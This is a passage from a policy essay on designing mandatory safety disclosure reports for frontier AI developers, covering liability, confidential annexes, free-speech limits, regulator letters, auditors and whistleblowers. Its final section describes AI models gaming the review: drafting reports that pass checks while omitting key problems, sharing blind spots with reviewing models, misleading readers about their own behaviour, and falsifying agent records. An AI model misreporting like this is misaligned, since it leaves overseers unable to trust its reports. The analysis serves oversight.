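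*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), takes a similar approach. It would penalise knowingly false statements, protect developers that correct their own errors in good faith, and never penalise a developer "for a truthful disclosure alone". Complying would not protect a developer from liability for actual harm, which is sensible because a company should not escape responsibility for a dangerous system by describing it accurately.

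| Design | Likely effect on the text | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private suits over misleading statements | Vague text, or silence | Silence is safest |
| Private suits over omissions too | Long lists | Important risks are hard to find |
| Regulator only | Depends on how closely it reads | Low fines, politics |
| Regulator, with a safe harbor for specific good-faith statements | More figures and forecasts | Someone must decide what counts as specific |

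The last weakness is serious, because judges have struggled for decades to decide which warnings are "meaningful". A regulator could reduce it by publishing examples of adequate and inadequate text and telling a developer within, say, 60 days whether its report qualifies.

Only Congress could make such a safe harbor complete. Investors in a listed developer can already bring a federal fraud suit over misleading public statements, including ones in a safety report, and a state legislature can't take that right away.

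### Candid text as evidence

If one of Larkfield's agents shut down a hospital's systems in April, the hospital's lawyers would quote the managers' admission that the monitoring had got worse. Chakravorti noted that Anthropic warned investors that its public statements on AI risk could be used this way.

Larkfield's worry is reasonable. The hospital could probably get the same facts from the company's internal records once the case was under way, but a public report would show the hospital's lawyers where to look and might lead them to sue.

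Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that good documentation lowers the liability of responsible developers. Their best evidence comes from the nuclear industry, where researchers who worked with judges, lawyers and insurers found that thorough records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. They also point out that following industry practice isn't always a defense. In 1932, a US court held a tugboat's owner at fault for not fitting a working radio, although many tugs had none.

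This argument helps a developer that finds a problem and fixes it promptly, but it does much less for one that writes down a problem and then leaves it alone for six months. That gives developers a reason to fix problems promptly, which is good for the public, but the second developer can also respond by not writing the problem down.

In US aviation law, people suing for damages after an accident can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions as evidence, but they can use the facts its investigators gathered. A similar compromise could stop plaintiffs from quoting a developer's narrative to prove the developer was at fault, unless the narrative was false. Plaintiffs could still demand the developer's logs and question its staff. They would lose a convenient piece of evidence, but the developer would be more likely to write frankly.

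Kierans and colleagues also suggest borrowing from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. Developers would document their safety practices in return for certification and a liability cap. That seems a large concession for better documentation, since, as they acknowledge, a cap limits what the company pays without limiting the damage.

### Trade secrets and dangerous detail

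Publishing some facts would help competitors, such as how much computing power a developer devotes to a new training method. Publishing others would help attackers, such as which of Larkfield's access controls an agent can change without review. Such details usually go in a confidential annex that only the regulator reads.

ARI goes further and makes most of the document confidential. Developers would report to the government on how far they had automated their own research, both every quarter and within four business days of a material change. The blueprint models these filings on the SEC's 10-Q and 8-K. Developers would have to base the filings on figures that an outsider can audit, such as the share of computing power spent on autonomous work and the share of AI output that a person had examined. Estimates that are harder to check, such as how many researchers the AI replaces, could only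 supplement those figures.

ARI wants public summaries for only one of the four categories of information, covering safety, evaluation and oversight, because it thinks this category is the least commercially sensitive and the most useful to the public. The choice seems right for the figures on human review. But the public would learn little about how quickly automation was progressing, the subject of Anthropic's November 2026 announcement.

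Developers can easily move everything informative into a confidential annex. California already receives confidential summaries of risks from internal use, and outsiders cannot tell whether they contain anything of substance. Three rules would help. The developer should state publicly how many items it has withheld and why. The regulator should check the public text against the annex to make sure it is not misleading. The developer should also publish withheld material once the reason for secrecy has passed. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and a developer could similarly describe a repaired weakness in its next report.

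For Larkfield, the public version could keep every figure in the table and the admission that the monitoring system had become less reliable. The annex would describe the text from agents that the system failed to interpret. A hospital deciding whether to restrict an agent's access needs the information in the public version but not the details in the annex.

A regulator that collects descriptions of several developers' weaknesses also becomes a target for spies. Examiners could read the most sensitive parts at each developer's offices instead of taking copies, though that would make it harder to compare companies.

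### Can the government make a company write this?

The First Amendment limits laws that compel speech as well as laws that restrict it, and it protects companies too. How closely a court examines a disclosure law depends largely on what the company must disclose. Under the lenient test from Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the government can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the rule is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that its rule is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest, and it usually loses.

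The conflict minerals case, National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC, shows where the lenient test can fail. In 2010 Congress required companies that use certain minerals to investigate whether they came from mines that financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some companies had to state in their SEC reports and on their websites that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In 2014 and again in 2015, a divided federal appeals court in Washington held that this requirement violated the First Amendment. The majority thought it forced a company to confess that its products were ethically tainted. The court left most of the rest of the rule in place, including the duty to investigate.

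X Corp. v. Bonta is a bigger obstacle, because it comes from the appeals court that covers California. A 2022 state law required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In September 2024 the court held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional, because it made companies express views on controversial subjects in categories the state had chosen, and the reports weren't advertising. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

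A safety narrative would resemble those reports in some ways. It too would be produced regularly, would not advertise anything and would require the company to give its judgement on a disputed subject. But whether a monitoring system caught 24 of 60 incidents is much less a matter of political opinion than what counts as hate speech.

Climate reports are perhaps a closer comparison. One California law requires large companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, and another requires them to publish a narrative report on their climate-related financial risks. In November 2025 the same appeals court suspended the risk-report law while business groups challenged it, but let the emissions law proceed. The court gave no reasons, so this is thin evidence that a required narrative is harder to defend in court than a requirement to publish figures.

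AI developers have also started to challenge disclosure laws in court. At the end of December 2025, xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their models. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels speech and is too vague. A federal district judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. The ruling is mildly encouraging for a required risk narrative, although a description of training data is far more factual than a forecast of danger.

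Lawmakers can reduce the legal risk by requiring figures and explanations in the company's own words, without making it publish a prescribed verdict such as "our models pose a catastrophic risk". They should also put the figures, the managers' explanation and the confidential annex in separate sections of the law, so that a court could strike down one and leave the others. The annex is probably the safest, because businesses routinely have to give regulators information that the public never sees. The managers' outlook is probably the most vulnerable to challenge, though it is also the part that existing AI laws mostly lack.

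Courts have generally treated the MD&A as part of regulating the sale of shares. OpenAI has not sold shares to the public, so a safety duty that covered it would need a different justification, presumably the government's interest in preventing serious harm.

### Do a regulator's letters improve the text?

Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, studied companies whose own risk factors had drawn no SEC comment. These companies changed their risk factors more the following year if the SEC had commented on those of their industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers. After a letter to the industry leader, they also wrote more company-specific text, which the researchers measured by removing language common in the industry or the wider market and counting what remained. Companies that became more specific were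 then less likely to get a letter about their new filings.

The SEC may write to an industry leader when a new risk appears, in which case other companies might have revised their text without the letter. The finding is still promising for frontier AI, because nearly every developer is either a leader or a close rival of one. One letter to Anthropic about its monitoring figures might improve the reports of four other companies.

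But this depends on the letters being public. The SEC publishes its letters after a review ends. If a safety regulator kept its correspondence secret, other developers could learn from it only through shared advisers. Bills and colleagues found that auditors pass on lessons from SEC letters to other clients in the same industry. A regulator could publish its letters and remove only the sensitive passages.

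*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* offers less encouraging evidence. Companies that used their industry's standard phrases were slightly less likely to get a letter from the SEC. This might have been because the SEC had not reviewed some of those companies that year, so the researchers repeated the test on 13,419 annual filings from companies that had received at least one letter on any subject. They found much the same result. They also read 200 letters about risk factors. In 40 of them, SEC staff asked the company to remove wording that qualified a warning, so staff evidently do notice when a company softens its text.

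Routine attention may also help. Ryans (2019), in *Textual Classification of SEC Comment Letters*, found that investors treated a company's reported earnings as more credible after it received a letter, mainly when the letter seemed unimportant. The finding concerns accounts rather than risk text, but it suggests that companies take more care when they know someone is reading.

The SEC may be the wrong body to review these narratives. When its staff also questioned companies about business with countries that sponsor terrorism, they asked fewer questions about the accounts and the MD&A and became more likely to miss an accounting error, according to Mayew (2020). Other kinds of risk factor did not have this effect, so extra work does not always distract the staff. But AI safety is at least as far from accounting as terrorism is, which favours a separate office. *Fewer Comment Letters, Sharper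 Focus* (Juarez) also reports that the SEC sent fewer letters in the year to June 2025.

### Auditors, signatures and whistleblowers

An auditor could check most of Larkfield's table. The auditor could draw its own sample of agent sessions, count the incidents and compare the result with the company's figure. It could not verify the forecast that incidents will keep rising until June, but it could check whether managers had a basis for that forecast.

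Who pays auditors affects how accurately they report. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this with factories in Gujarat, India, in an experiment published in 2013. Normally each factory chose and paid the firm that measured its pollution, and auditors often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. ARI's blueprint has several of the same features. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, auditors would rotate, and in the final phase the government would assign one of the two auditors for each type of risk.

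The law could also require executives to sign the report. Since 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of a US public company have had to certify its annual and quarterly reports, and can go to prison for up to 20 years if they wilfully certify a false one. Having to sign gives executives a reason to question their staff before they publish. But prosecutors have to prove what the executive knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under this law, and a jury acquitted him in 2005 although five of his former finance chiefs testified against him. Executives can also sign boilerplate without risk, because it is true.

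The certificate should therefore include a statement that a vague report would make false. For example, an executive could certify that the report includes every unresolved safety problem that staff had raised with senior managers since the last report. An investigator could check that statement against emails and meeting notes. ARI would require each developer to name an officer responsible for its safety framework, and that officer would be an obvious choice to sign the certificate.

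Whistleblowers can provide evidence of what managers knew and left out, which auditors and signatures mostly can't. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects if their information leads to penalties above $1 million, and has paid out more than $2 billion. SB 53's small fines would make that formula nearly worthless, so an AI law would need fixed rewards or larger penalties. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set up a confidential channel that employees could use to report incidents, but did not protect them from being fired for using it. A promise of anonymity is not enough, because the staff who know about a weakness may belong to a team of ten people.

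### Five companies and one office

There are too few developers for a regulator to tell from large statistical studies or share prices whether the reports were informative. Anthropic also warned, in a passage that Ortutay quotes, that a serious incident at any frontier developer could affect the others, which gives the companies a common interest in dull reports.

The industry is small enough, though, for a regulator to read every report closely. The SEC aims to review each public company at least once every three years, but if five developers each filed two safety reports a year, an office with 20 examiners working 220 days each could spend 440 working days on every report. ARI proposes a standing team for this, modelled on the one the Federal Reserve uses to supervise the largest banks. Such a team could remember what a developer wrote a year earlier and ask why a promised fix had not been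 made.

The office could also measure how well the reports predict events. Suppose each report had to include five forecasts that someone could check within a year, each with a probability. Five developers reporting twice a year would produce 50 forecasts. If managers gave each a probability of 80%, about 40 should come true. If only 25 did, the office would have good evidence that managers were overconfident, without relying on share prices or waiting for a catastrophe. Managers could choose easy forecasts to improve their score, so the regulator would have to set some of the questions.

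Examiners who spend years with one company may come to share its assumptions or hope to work there. To reduce this risk, ARI would rotate examiners and restrict moves between the regulator and the developers. Both rules would be hard to follow, because few people understand frontier models well and developers pay far more than the government does.

### If AI writes the report and the review

Mowshowitz already describes most prospectus text as ripe for AI-written filler that no one will read. A developer could easily ask its model to draft the safety report, and an overworked regulator could ask a model to review it. The drafting model could learn from earlier reviews which phrases pass. It could then fill the report with names and figures while still leaving out what mattered, which would make specific detail almost as easy to fake as a generic warning.

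Using AI for both drafting and review can also hide errors. Suppose a drafting model leaves out 20% of the important problems, and a reviewing model misses 20% of omissions. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of the problems get past both, but if they are copies of the same model with the same blind spots, up to 20% could. A model might also mislead readers if the report is about its own behaviour, and METR has found falsified passages in agents' records.

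Banning AI from the process would be unrealistic and probably harmful. Nobody can read hundreds of millions of transcripts, and a Claude model flagged one place in Anthropic's August draft as too reassuring. A regulator could instead use models from a different developer for its review and have people read a random sample of the original transcripts. It could also interview the executive who signed the report and ask why the monitoring got worse, what the company tried first, and what would make it stop using the system. An executive who had only approved a model's draft would find those questions hard to answer.
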